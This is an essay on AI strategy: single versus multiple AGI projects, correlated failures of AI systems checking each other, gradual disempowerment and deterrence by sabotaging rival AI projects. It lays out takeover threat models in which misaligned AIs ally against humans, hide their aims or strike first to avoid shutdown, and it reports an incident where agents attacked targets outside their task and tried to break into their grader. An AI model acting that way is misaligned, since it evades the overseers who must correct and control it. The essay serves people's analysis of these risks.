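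A balance of power would give people more chances to learn. If the first powerful AI is misaligned but can't take over, developers can study what went wrong and build the next one differently. Alignment researchers in 2015 could hardly have aligned the chatbots of the 2020s without seeing any first. This advantage also depends on a gradual takeoff, because people need time between failures to work out what caused them. The precautions that stop a misaligned AI from taking over would also stop an aligned one from disabling its misaligned rivals.

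### How AIs might combine against people

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* disputes the hope that people can play misaligned AIs off against each other. People who hold this hope reason that AIs whose goals conflict with humanity's probably have goals that conflict with each other's, so an AI that supervises another would seem to have no reason to protect it.

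Two AIs with different goals can still both gain from ending human control if they expect people to retrain them or shut them down. An AI that informs on the other benefits only if people keep their promise to reward it, and people who have just discovered a plot may prefer to shut down every AI involved. It is also hard to design incentives that make betrayal the better choice for AIs that are cleverer than the designer. If all of them would do better by cooperating, they have good reason to look for a way to do so that the designer missed.

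The colonial powers are a discouraging precedent. European states fought each other for centuries, but at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, without any African states taking part. Siam, by contrast, stayed independent, partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies. Humanity might survive among rival AIs for a similar reason, but only if it had something to offer each of them that they couldn't easily take or make themselves.

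AIs may also be better than states at keeping agreements. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) reports that Yudkowsky expects them to reach deals that give each at least as much as it could win by fighting. Ideally for the AIs, they would read each other's code, negotiate, and all adopt one shared set of goals. According to the essay, it would probably not work quite like this, because an AI's values may not exist in a form that others can read and combine, and an AI might deceive others about the code it is running.

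Having several AIs may also create a risk of war between them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational parties may fight, despite the losses, if they have reasons to mislead each other about their strength or can't trust each other to keep a bargain. They think both conditions would hold among AIs. A follower gains little from making concessions to a leader that can still attack later, when the leader may be stronger. If AIs could verify each other's intentions, they would have less reason to fight, and humanity would be less likely to be caught in a war between them. But the AIs could also unite against people more easily, which could leave humanity with no leverage over them.

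Misaligned AIs might reveal themselves by attacking early, because every new AI is a potential rival to the existing ones. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of overpowering humanity today and must then defeat every other AI, each with an equal chance of winning. If its chance against humanity doubles every year while the number of AIs doubles every two years, its overall chance rises from 1% to 4% in four years, and it should wait. If the two rates are reversed, its overall chance falls to 0.25%, and it should attack at once, although it will almost certainly fail. Many slowly improving AIs might therefore attack and fail, which would alert people to the danger.

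This argument assumes that an AI cares only about winning outright and doesn't join an alliance. It also assumes a slow takeoff. When capabilities rise quickly, an AI's odds of winning improve faster than rivals appear, so it does best to stay hidden until it can win.

### When one failure is enough

Suppose each of *n* AI systems is dangerously misaligned with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is misaligned is then

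1 − 0.9^n,

which is 10% for one system, about 41% for five and 65% for ten. If a single misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, each extra system makes the world more dangerous.

This figure can mislead because developers who share training methods may also share mistakes. The table compares five independent systems with five that may share a flaw. In every row, each system has a 10% chance of being misaligned. The middle row assumes a 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes all five misaligned, and the rest of each system's risk is independent.

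| Source of the risk | At least one of five is misaligned | At least three of five are misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Separate flaws only | 41% | 0.9% |
| A shared flaw and separate flaws | 28% | 5% |
| A shared flaw only | 10% | 10% |

Shared flaws make it less likely that at least one system is misaligned, but more likely that most of them are. The effect on safety depends on whether good systems can contain bad ones. If one bad system is enough for disaster, five independent systems are about four times as dangerous as one. If a majority of good systems can always contain a bad minority, five independent systems are more than ten times safer than one. That advantage shrinks to a factor of two in the middle row and disappears in the last row.

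Whether good AI systems could contain a bad one probably depends on how it attacks. Good systems could monitor networks, repair software and cut off the bad system's access to chips. They might be much less able to protect people from a new biological virus, because an attacker needs only one that works, while defenders have to detect it, make a vaccine and get it to billions of people. If attackers have a large advantage in even one field, having many good systems may not be enough.

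Having AI systems check each other's work is a milder form of containment, and it too is weaker when the systems fail in similar ways. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that a shared failure can look just like genuine agreement. If every agent confidently reaches the same wrong conclusion and none reports a problem, a person watching them sees a system that seems to be working. Two models from different companies are probably better at checking each other than two copies of one model, but less so if one company trained its model on the other's outputs.

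The calculation also treats each developer as building one system. In practice, each new generation brings a new risk of misalignment. If five companies each build four generations in a year, and every generation has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance of at least one failure is 88%. A single company that builds 20 generations faces the same odds, so a self-improving AI with no competitors still has this problem. The systems that would have to contain a failure may also be out of date. Containment is much more plausible in a gradual takeoff, where a misaligned system is only slightly more capable than the aligned ones from the previous generation.

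### How people could lose control without a takeover

Both sides of the argument so far are about AIs that seek power. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or AI causing it. In one, companies adopt software that automates management. Those that hold back lose business to faster competitors, so nearly all automate. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, too quickly for banks and regulators to follow, and sell goods to people so cheaply that nobody can show in court that the companies do harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

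Critch then changes the details so that engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate and keep up with the trade, but the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter who carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group keeps going if one person wanders off, and that person tends to rejoin it. On this view, aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not help much, because another company would take its place. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure and giving AIs strong preferences against sidelining people.

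The stories don't show that competition would be fatal if the AIs were aligned. A company whose AI served its owners could automate as thoroughly and trade as fast as a company with a misaligned AI, then spend its profits on what the owners want, presumably including breathable air. In Critch's story, the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training, so their AIs are misaligned from the start. His argument is stronger for shared resources. Each owner gains from their own company's pollution and suffers only a small part of the harm, so a company that served its owners perfectly could still help ruin the atmosphere.

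*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a more general risk, that people could lose influence over economies and governments even if each AI does what its designers intend. People have this influence partly because they vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments need their work. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does most of the work, people lose their main source of income and with it much of their influence as consumers. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some oil-rich states. Machines that replace soldiers and police may also fire on a crowd when people might have refused.

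Competition makes this hard to resist. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses to one that lets AI decide, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers fears falling behind one that doesn't. A remedy in one area can also cause trouble in another. For example, if the government supports people out of the profits from AI, they become dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

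One dominant project would remove some of this pressure, since it could keep people in charge without losing to a rival. But it wouldn't need human labour any more than competing companies would, and people would have just as little leverage if it treated them badly. So only the part of the argument about competition favours a single actor.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario shows society moving towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Its feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas people have often resisted and redirected new technologies. People also act on what they expect, so the expectation of superintelligence could cause major social conflict before superintelligence exists, just as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank.

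Kulveit and colleagues do consider why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, but they might not succeed. A strike puts little pressure on an employer that no longer needs workers, so people would have to act while employers still need their labour. A slow takeoff would give them time to do so, but it would also leave time for gradual disempowerment, because institutions take years to stop depending on people.

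In another of Critch's stories, which moves faster, a company releases software that lets anyone build automated organisations that make deals by themselves. By day 150 these organisations are doing business with almost every major company, and in the second year the three fastest-growing ones divide the Earth among themselves. Slowing the takeoff would help, but perhaps less than against a single AI planning a coup, because more time would make that AI easier to catch but would not stop the competition.

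### One Western project or several

Governments can influence the number of developers more directly than the number of AIs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would change if Western countries merged their AI companies into a single project. Its authors describe the research note as rough.

A merger would end the race between the companies. Teams inside the project might still compete, but none could gain by selling an unsafe product before another company did. According to the note, regulation could also restrain several companies, and competition sometimes improves safety. Companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. That last condition is hard to meet, since customers can't easily see whether an AI is hiding its aims. In most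 of the race models, close rivals also take more risks. Judged only by its effect on domestic racing, a merger looks better, especially in a fast takeoff, when a month's delay could decide the race and regulators would have little time to write rules.

The effect of a merger on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leading American company is 12 months from some dangerous level of AI and China is 15 months from it. If pooling compute makes the Americans 50% faster, they get there in eight months and have a seven-month lead to use for safety work. But if China responds by merging its own projects and gets there in 11 months, the lead is back to three months and both countries have less time to prepare. A merged project might also be slower than expected, because of bureaucracy or because fewer groups try out new ideas. China might try to slow it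 down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. It would also be politically difficult to pause a project that the government had set up to beat China. A merger would therefore help most if takeoff began soon afterwards, before China could respond.

Merging the companies' projects could also either help or harm security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and probably better government protection, but foreign spies would have a stronger motive to attack it. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. Forethought concludes that a merger is more likely to keep a model's weights away from smaller groups than from China, which has the resources and motive for a serious attempt. Without a merger, the government could still help secure several companies or require them to protect themselves.

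Whether a single project is safer than several developers can depend on whether one compares them on the same date or at the same level of AI. If merging the developers speeds up research, dangerous models arrive earlier, and the project has less time to build its defences against theft. Theft would do the most damage in a fast takeoff, because a thief with enough chips could soon use the stolen model to build better ones.

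### Who would control a single project

Forethought objects to a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. No other Western developer would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing by the merged project. The project would have less reason to sell its best AI to the public, so everyone else would be weaker relative to it. It would also be closer to the American government, since a president can supervise one project much more closely than five. With fewer outside experts able to examine the AI, someone could more easily make it secretly loyal to one person, which would make a coup easier.

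Rules could limit these dangers. For example, the government could let private companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or forbid the project from lobbying politicians. But a very powerful project might ignore such rules or have them changed. Competing companies don't need a rule to make them sell their products, because they would lose money if they stopped.

The note concludes, with great uncertainty, that a merger would probably do more harm than good. This conclusion may depend on its estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is less than 10%, which is lower than many others in the field estimate. Suppose a merger removes a quarter of the risk of an AI takeover but adds five percentage points to the risk of a dictatorship, and the two outcomes are equally bad. The merger would remove two points of takeover risk if that risk is 8%, which is less than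 the five it adds, but ten points if the risk is 40%. People who agree about a merger's effects can therefore still disagree about whether to have one, because they start from different estimates of the takeover risk.

A government project would also lack the outside oversight that restrains private companies. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, if the intelligence explosion were fast, lasted long enough and needed little help from outsiders. A private company is the least likely to do so, because its government can watch it and take it over. Other countries could still put pressure on a national project by threatening war or refusing to supply parts needed to make chips.

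If this outcome is a serious possibility, Forethought would still rather have governments in charge than a company, which might align its AI to a chief executive or a few large shareholders. It would prefer several democratic countries to share control, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Their agreement would be temporary. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain votes by rapidly creating digital citizens. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* adds that a joint project would have more legitimacy than a purely American one. But an alliance that controlled the whole chip supply chain would be harder for outsiders to restrain. Countries left out might steal the model weights, cut corners on safety or attack, so Forethought would offer them large benefits and credible guarantees of their independence.

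A fast takeoff strengthens both the best argument for merging AI projects, that racing between companies is dangerous, and the best argument against it, that whoever controls the merged project would be too powerful. A slow takeoff weakens both, because regulators would have time to restrain several companies, and courts, voters and foreign competitors would have time to restrain one. Takeoff speed therefore affects how much is at stake in the choice, but does not determine whether merging is right.

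Forethought thinks it more useful to improve whichever arrangement comes about. With several companies, for example, the government could require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute is compute adjusted for better algorithms. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold every year, this keeps rivals within about a year of the leader. That would have changed nothing among the top American companies in late 2026. If it grows tenfold every month, rivals stay within about a month. The rule limits the gap in effective compute instead of the gap in time, so it would start to matter when a small lead became most valuable. But in the faster case, the regulator would have to enforce a new sale every few weeks against a company with better AI than its own.

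## Deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects

Governments can regulate or merge the AI companies on their own territory. They have no such power over a rival's companies, but they can threaten to sabotage the rival's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that the great powers will do this. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and expect the threat to restrain all sides without a treaty. Critics think it would fail or start a war.

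### From spying to missiles

A government has two reasons to fear a rival's intelligence explosion. A rival that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it may be able to dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control, the AI may endanger every country, including those that had no part in building it. Stopping the project prevents both outcomes, so a government doesn't have to decide which is more likely.

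In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine that China has overtaken the American laboratories and is on the verge of self-improving AI. The United States would presumably not just wait, and by the same reasoning, neither would China if the Americans were ahead.

The response would probably start with spies finding out what the rival was building and where. An insider could then corrupt the training data, or hackers could introduce faults so that the finished model performed badly and nobody knew why. The usual precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If hidden sabotage failed, the attacker could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next step would be missile strikes on data centres and power plants, and after that threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step is harder to deny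 than the one before and more likely to bring retaliation.

A government that expects its AI project to be attacked before it succeeds has less to gain from a bid for dominance, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to hold back. Data centres are hard to protect because they are large, need a great deal of power and cooling, and would take years longer to build underground. To keep the arrangement stable, the paper recommends that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, keep data centres exposed to attack but far from cities, and perhaps install off-switches under joint control.

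*Against racing to AGI* doesn't count MAIM as a form of racing, because each side slows the other down instead of speeding itself up. But it points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable. Very good computer security could therefore make deterrence less stable, even though it is desirable in almost every other way. It protects model weights from theft, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend it as a way to discourage AIs from attacking each other.

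Sabotage is also a weak deterrent against a government that badly wants to win. Suppose a government values dominance 20 times as much as what it would lose from successful sabotage. It then does best to continue unless the sabotage has more than about a 95% chance of success. Less reliable sabotage may delay the project, but the threat of it won't deter the government. To deter it, the attacker has to threaten something the government values more than the project, which means using the top steps of the escalation ladder, where the risk of nuclear war is greatest. Every game in the AI Futures Project's role-play exercises includes cyberattacks, and the players usually keep racing anyway.

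### Who believes that the first to finish will rule

A state would risk war over a rival's AI only if it believed that the AI could change who holds power or who survives. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts expert opinion on this into the dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines. According to the dominance doctrine, the first state with superintelligence will be able to control it and could easily disarm its rivals, perhaps with defences that stop nuclear missiles, cyberattacks that disable retaliation, or swarms of autonomous weapons. Under the extinction doctrine, progress will be equally fast but nobody will be able to control the AI. According to the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much of people's work without letting any one state overpower the rest.

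Leaders have a reason to sabotage a rival's AI project if they accept the dominance or extinction doctrine, but not if they accept the replacement doctrine. In that case, they would see an attack on a data centre as an unprovoked attack on an ordinary industry. MAIM therefore works only if both governments are worried at about the same time. If only one is, it may issue threats that the other doesn't understand or believe.

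Some supporters of the dominance doctrine hope that a group of democracies will get ahead and then use diplomacy, rather than a first strike, to press other countries to give up dangerous AI. They don't confidently predict that the democracies will win.

The evidence is mixed on whether leaders believe the winner of an AI race takes everything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung in October 2026, quotes President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cites a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. But the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which is odd behaviour for a government that believes this.

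Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is almost entirely the creation of people associated with the United States, many of them in the technology industry. Some Chinese developers do talk about self-improving AI, as Luo Fuli of Xiaomi did in March 2026. A company's research plan is very different from a state's bid for world power, but a foreign intelligence service might not be able to tell them apart.

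### Why a declining state might strike now

Fearon developed his theory of war for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply it to AIs. The part relevant to MAIM is the commitment problem. If one state is about to become much stronger, it can promise to treat the other well, but nothing will force it to keep that promise later. The other state may then prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

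Suppose a declining state and its rival dispute benefits worth 100 in total (all numbers here are invented). The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war today and would lose 15 in the fighting whether or not it won, so war is worth 50 − 15 = 35 to it. Once its rival has superintelligence, its chance of winning will fall to 10%. It would then expect to lose more by fighting than it would gain, so the rival could safely give it nothing. A promise of half the benefits, worth 50, would prevent the war today, but the declining state can't trust its rival to keep it.

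The rising state could instead make concessions before the balance shifts. If the shift is slow, so that 40 of the 100 arrive before it, the rising state can offer up to 40 and keep the peace. If only 5 arrive before it, the rising state can't offer enough. An intelligence explosion could shift power within months, leaving very little time for concessions. The jointly controlled off-switches in *Superintelligence Strategy* are best understood as an answer to this problem, since a rival that can switch off a state's data centres doesn't need to trust that state as much. Rendall and colleagues also mention a hope that advanced AI will help countries make binding commitments, but that help might arrive after the period when they most need it.

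Nuclear weapons make war more destructive. If the damage to the declining state would be 60 instead of 15, fighting is worth −10 to it, and even a very bad peace is better. A deliberate all-out attack is therefore unlikely. Sabotage is more tempting because it takes few resources and might not lead to war. If a state considers nuclear war ten times as bad as domination, and sabotage would work 60% of the time, sabotage is worthwhile as long as the chance that it leads to nuclear war is below 6%. The 6% limit assumes that the rival's project would certainly bring domination if it weren't sabotaged. If the chance of that is only 30%, the limit falls to 1.8%.

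Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would take the risk. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and many policymakers dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the rival's programme. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so it's hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks harmless. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney share their doubts in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if its rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

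A threat to bomb data centres is hard to believe before an intelligence explosion begins, but by the time there is clear evidence of one, there may be only weeks left to act.

### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side can still retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither gains by striking first and both can wait. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on striking a rival's AI project before it is finished. A state that waits too long may find that the rival's new AI can block its hackers and perhaps its missiles.

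| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotaging AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Satellites can count missile silos and bombers, though submarines are hard to find | Satellites can see large data centres, but not what the chips are computing or how good the algorithms are |
| Red line | A nuclear explosion is unmistakable | Research becomes more automated by degrees |
| Speed of change | A new arsenal takes years to build | An intelligence explosion might take months or weeks |
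| Second strike | Hidden forces can retaliate after an attack | The ability to respond may disappear once the rival succeeds |

The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr thinks the basic threat isn't credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress wouldn't be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious moment to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone hit it could also prevent the attack. That would give states a reason to speed up, the opposite of what MAIM is meant to achieve.

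AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. METR's experience at Anthropic supports this, because even with the company's cooperation, METR could estimate the speed-up only within a wide range. A foreign spy agency might steal better documents than METR was allowed to publish, but it would have to interpret them without help. Rivals' activities were also hard to observe under earlier arms control agreements. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned its true size only from defectors.

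*Superintelligence Strategy* has partial answers to these criticisms. The attacker doesn't need to hit every data centre if hackers can spoil an important training run. It can also threaten targets outside the AI industry, which are easier to reach. Clear warnings, inspections and joint off-switches would reduce the danger of a mistake. A false alarm would usually do much less harm than one in a nuclear crisis, since an unnecessary cyberattack might set a project back by weeks without killing anyone.

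The first answer works well for a single large training run but less well for recursive self-improvement, because an AI that does research produces many small improvements and its developer can keep copies in several places. Joint off-switches would help more, but two governments that could agree to install them would already have solved much of the problem that MAIM is meant to avoid. The limited harm from a false alarm is also a drawback, because it makes attacks easier to order on weak evidence.

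Another possible reply is that MAIM is a prediction, so it doesn't matter whether anyone likes it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats it as a prediction and breaks the argument into three claims that can be judged separately, beginning with what China would expect to happen if the United States built superintelligence first. States may well sabotage each other's AI, as they already hack each other's infrastructure, and still fail to deter anyone. It seems much safer to predict that states will sabotage each other's projects than that the threat of sabotage will make them hold back.

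### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues would rather avoid the race than rely on threats to stop it. They argue that a race exposes the United States to three dangers. At most one country can win, and it might be China. The race could also cause a war, and the winner could lose control of its AI, in which case both countries lose. The United States partly creates the first danger itself, since China may start racing because it believes the United States already has.

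War could start in several ways without a planned attack. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think, which may tempt them to let AI decide when to launch nuclear missiles. Weaker states that are losing ground would be the most tempted, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of the decision. A state might also enter a crisis overconfident because it does not know that its enemy has already hacked its weapons. These risks are worse because China claims Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

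The most serious fear is that superintelligence could neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by shooting down every missile. Fearon doubts this in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. By Rendall and colleagues' account, he argues that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Brilliant weapon designs would also still have to go through procurement and production. He also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence if, by hypothesis, people can't conceive of it.

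Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be real, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the danger, but it gives no reason to think the danger is likely. Their stronger point is that leaders who fear their nuclear forces won't survive may be quicker to launch in a crisis, even if those forces would survive. So even if Fearon is right about submarines, his argument would not make the world much safer unless governments believed it.

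The third danger, loss of control, can lead to a conflict between people and an AI. People may want to shut down an AI before it becomes too strong, and an AI that expects this has a reason to act first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. Sabotage by a foreign government could make such a conflict more likely, because a company under attack might skip tests to make up for lost time or give its AI more freedom to defend the network. Discussions of MAIM seldom mention this risk, even though loss of control is one of the two outcomes MAIM is supposed to prevent.

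Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons against it. A government races because it thinks superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage. If it is right, its rivals have good reason to attack before it finishes. An AI strong enough to overpower another great power may also be strong enough to escape its makers, and a government that can dominate the world can probably dominate its own citizens. They conclude that states face a problem of trust more than a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer to stop if it were sure that the other would stop too.

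AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* makes a similar argument. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hopes for an "eternal 1991" in which the United States and its allies would permanently hold the kind of superiority they had after the Soviet collapse. The article calls this vision a mirage.

The argument works well against anyone who expects superintelligence to bring enormous power but not enormous danger. It is less decisive against a government that thinks it can finish in secret, or that its AI will be much better at defeating foreigners than at deceiving its developers. It also doesn't help a government that is sure its rival will race regardless, as in Carlsmith's example.

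### Shared off-switches, and a strategy of keeping options open

A multi-sovereign version of MAIM, proposed in 2026, would replace threats between two superpowers with an international organisation that holds most of the world's frontier compute at a few sites and develops AI there for its members. A country that broke the rules would lose access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and in the worst cases to the chips. Member states could also switch off the compute themselves. The suggested threshold is about 30% of members, so in an organisation of 20 countries, any six could stop the work. If the wrong people took control of the organisation, a state with missiles could still destroy the sites, which would be far from any city.

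This arrangement is easier to monitor than two secret national programmes, and it gives smaller countries a say. But six members could also stop the work to win a trade dispute, or because a great power told them to. A few sites with shared off-switches would be a tempting target for hackers. Better algorithms would also make secret work steadily easier. By the proposal's estimate, the capability of a fixed set of chips may be growing roughly tenfold a year. If so, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 next year and ten in three years. The organisation could keep lowering its limits, but it would soon have to monitor ordinary computer rooms.

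The leading countries would also have to join. Under the proposal, Britain, France and the European Union might be able to pressure them, partly by announcing in advance, in somewhat ambiguous terms, when they would intervene against an uncontrolled project. Ambiguity lets a government back out of a threat it regrets, but it also makes the red line less clear, and unclear red lines are already one of MAIM's main weaknesses.

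AI 2040's *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, also deliberately creates "mutually assured compute destruction", but as part of a negotiated slowdown in which all AI research is public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In *Plan A* the threat supports an agreement, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope it can deter rivals without one.

RAND took a more cautious approach in *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, released in September 2026 and summarised by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). RAND considers seven broad strategies. Under Dominance, the United States leads AI development and suppresses everyone else's. Under Deterrence, the United States stops its own frontier development above certain thresholds and uses every available means to prevent foreign programmes, destroying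 them if necessary. The other strategies include a global moratorium, joint development with China, reliance on markets, and, if all else fails, settlements where some people could survive.

RAND doesn't choose among them, because too much is unknown. Two of the five uncertainties it lists matter especially for MAIM. States have much less reason to sabotage rival projects if no state can gain a decisive advantage from AI, and the threat isn't credible if nobody can suppress a rival's programme. RAND therefore recommends a strategy called Freedom of Action, which means investing now in measures that would be useful in many futures, such as better information about foreign AI and compute, tools for verifying agreements, AI safety research, and emergency plans.

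Most of these would be useful whether or not MAIM works. But keeping every option open is hard. A country that prepares to destroy foreign data centres will find it harder to persuade their owners to accept inspections, and some options will disappear if takeoff is fast. Clark thinks current American policy is mostly acceleration, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

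Other RAND researchers put more weight on surviving shocks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr also prefers restraint and resilience to threats. A country that could withstand its rival's new AI would have less reason to start a preventive war. But a more resilient AI industry is also harder to sabotage, so the United States can't fully follow this advice and also keep its data centres vulnerable, as MAIM requires.

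### When the target is several companies

Several private companies develop frontier AI, whereas MAIM is easiest to imagine with one large state project on each side. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that these companies also hold most of the knowledge of what the models can do. This affects how much a saboteur can achieve and who would have to be deterred.

If a saboteur has an 80% chance of disabling any one project and the attempts are independent, it has a 51% chance of disabling all three of three projects and a 33% chance of disabling all five of five. The attempts probably wouldn't be fully independent, because companies may use the same cloud providers, chip suppliers, electricity grids and software, and an attack on something they share could hurt all of them. Such an attack would also hit hospitals, banks and other customers, so the country attacked would be more likely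 to treat it as an act of war.

How long sabotage delays the first intelligence explosion depends on how far behind the next company is. Suppose an attack sets a company back by a year. If the leader is six months ahead of everyone else, disabling it causes a six-month delay. If three companies are each a month apart, disabling the leader causes a one-month delay, and disabling the first two causes a two-month delay. A much longer delay requires disabling all three, and the fourth company may not be far behind. The top American companies were so close in late 2026 that China would have had to sabotage all of them to gain more than a short delay, and then keep them from recovering.

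Sabotage might also change who leads. If China disabled the leading American AI projects, its own developers, which were roughly three months behind at the time, could take the lead. The United States would then have good reason to believe that China had attacked to get ahead, whatever Beijing said about safety. A saboteur that wanted a pause would also have to stop its own companies, in a way the other side could see.

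Threats against companies also have to work through governments. A chief executive may take a risk that the president would not, and may cross a red line before any official knows about it. A company may delay telling the government because disclosure could bring regulation and another month of secrecy could give it the lead. A foreign threat gives the government a strong reason to watch its companies more closely, which may be the most useful effect MAIM could have. But the government has to be able to monitor and stop them. It can stop a single state project with one order, whereas stopping several competing companies requires rules, inspectors, and confidence among the companies that the others are stopping too.

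## Speed limits, accords and halts proposed in 2026

A slowdown among several companies needs either their agreement or a law. In late 2025, researchers proposed a worldwide ban on large training runs. Companies and governments put forward milder measures in the second half of 2026, including a two-week wait at a single company and a voluntary safety accord. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government in July to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a given level of capability.

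### Amodei's case for slowing down

Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to break into the "grader" that scored their performance.

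Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own.

He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of the day couldn't deceive or plan in any serious way, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes that gaining even a year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

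His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. A company that refuses gains little speed, but it keeps its secrets and avoids embarrassing reports. The evaluators are valuable mainly because they could make it possible to check other promises, including promises about speed.

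### A waiting period between one model and the next

On 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and companies would have to accept embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, a closed loop with no human intervention or understanding. Under the fifth principle, pacing, the government would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

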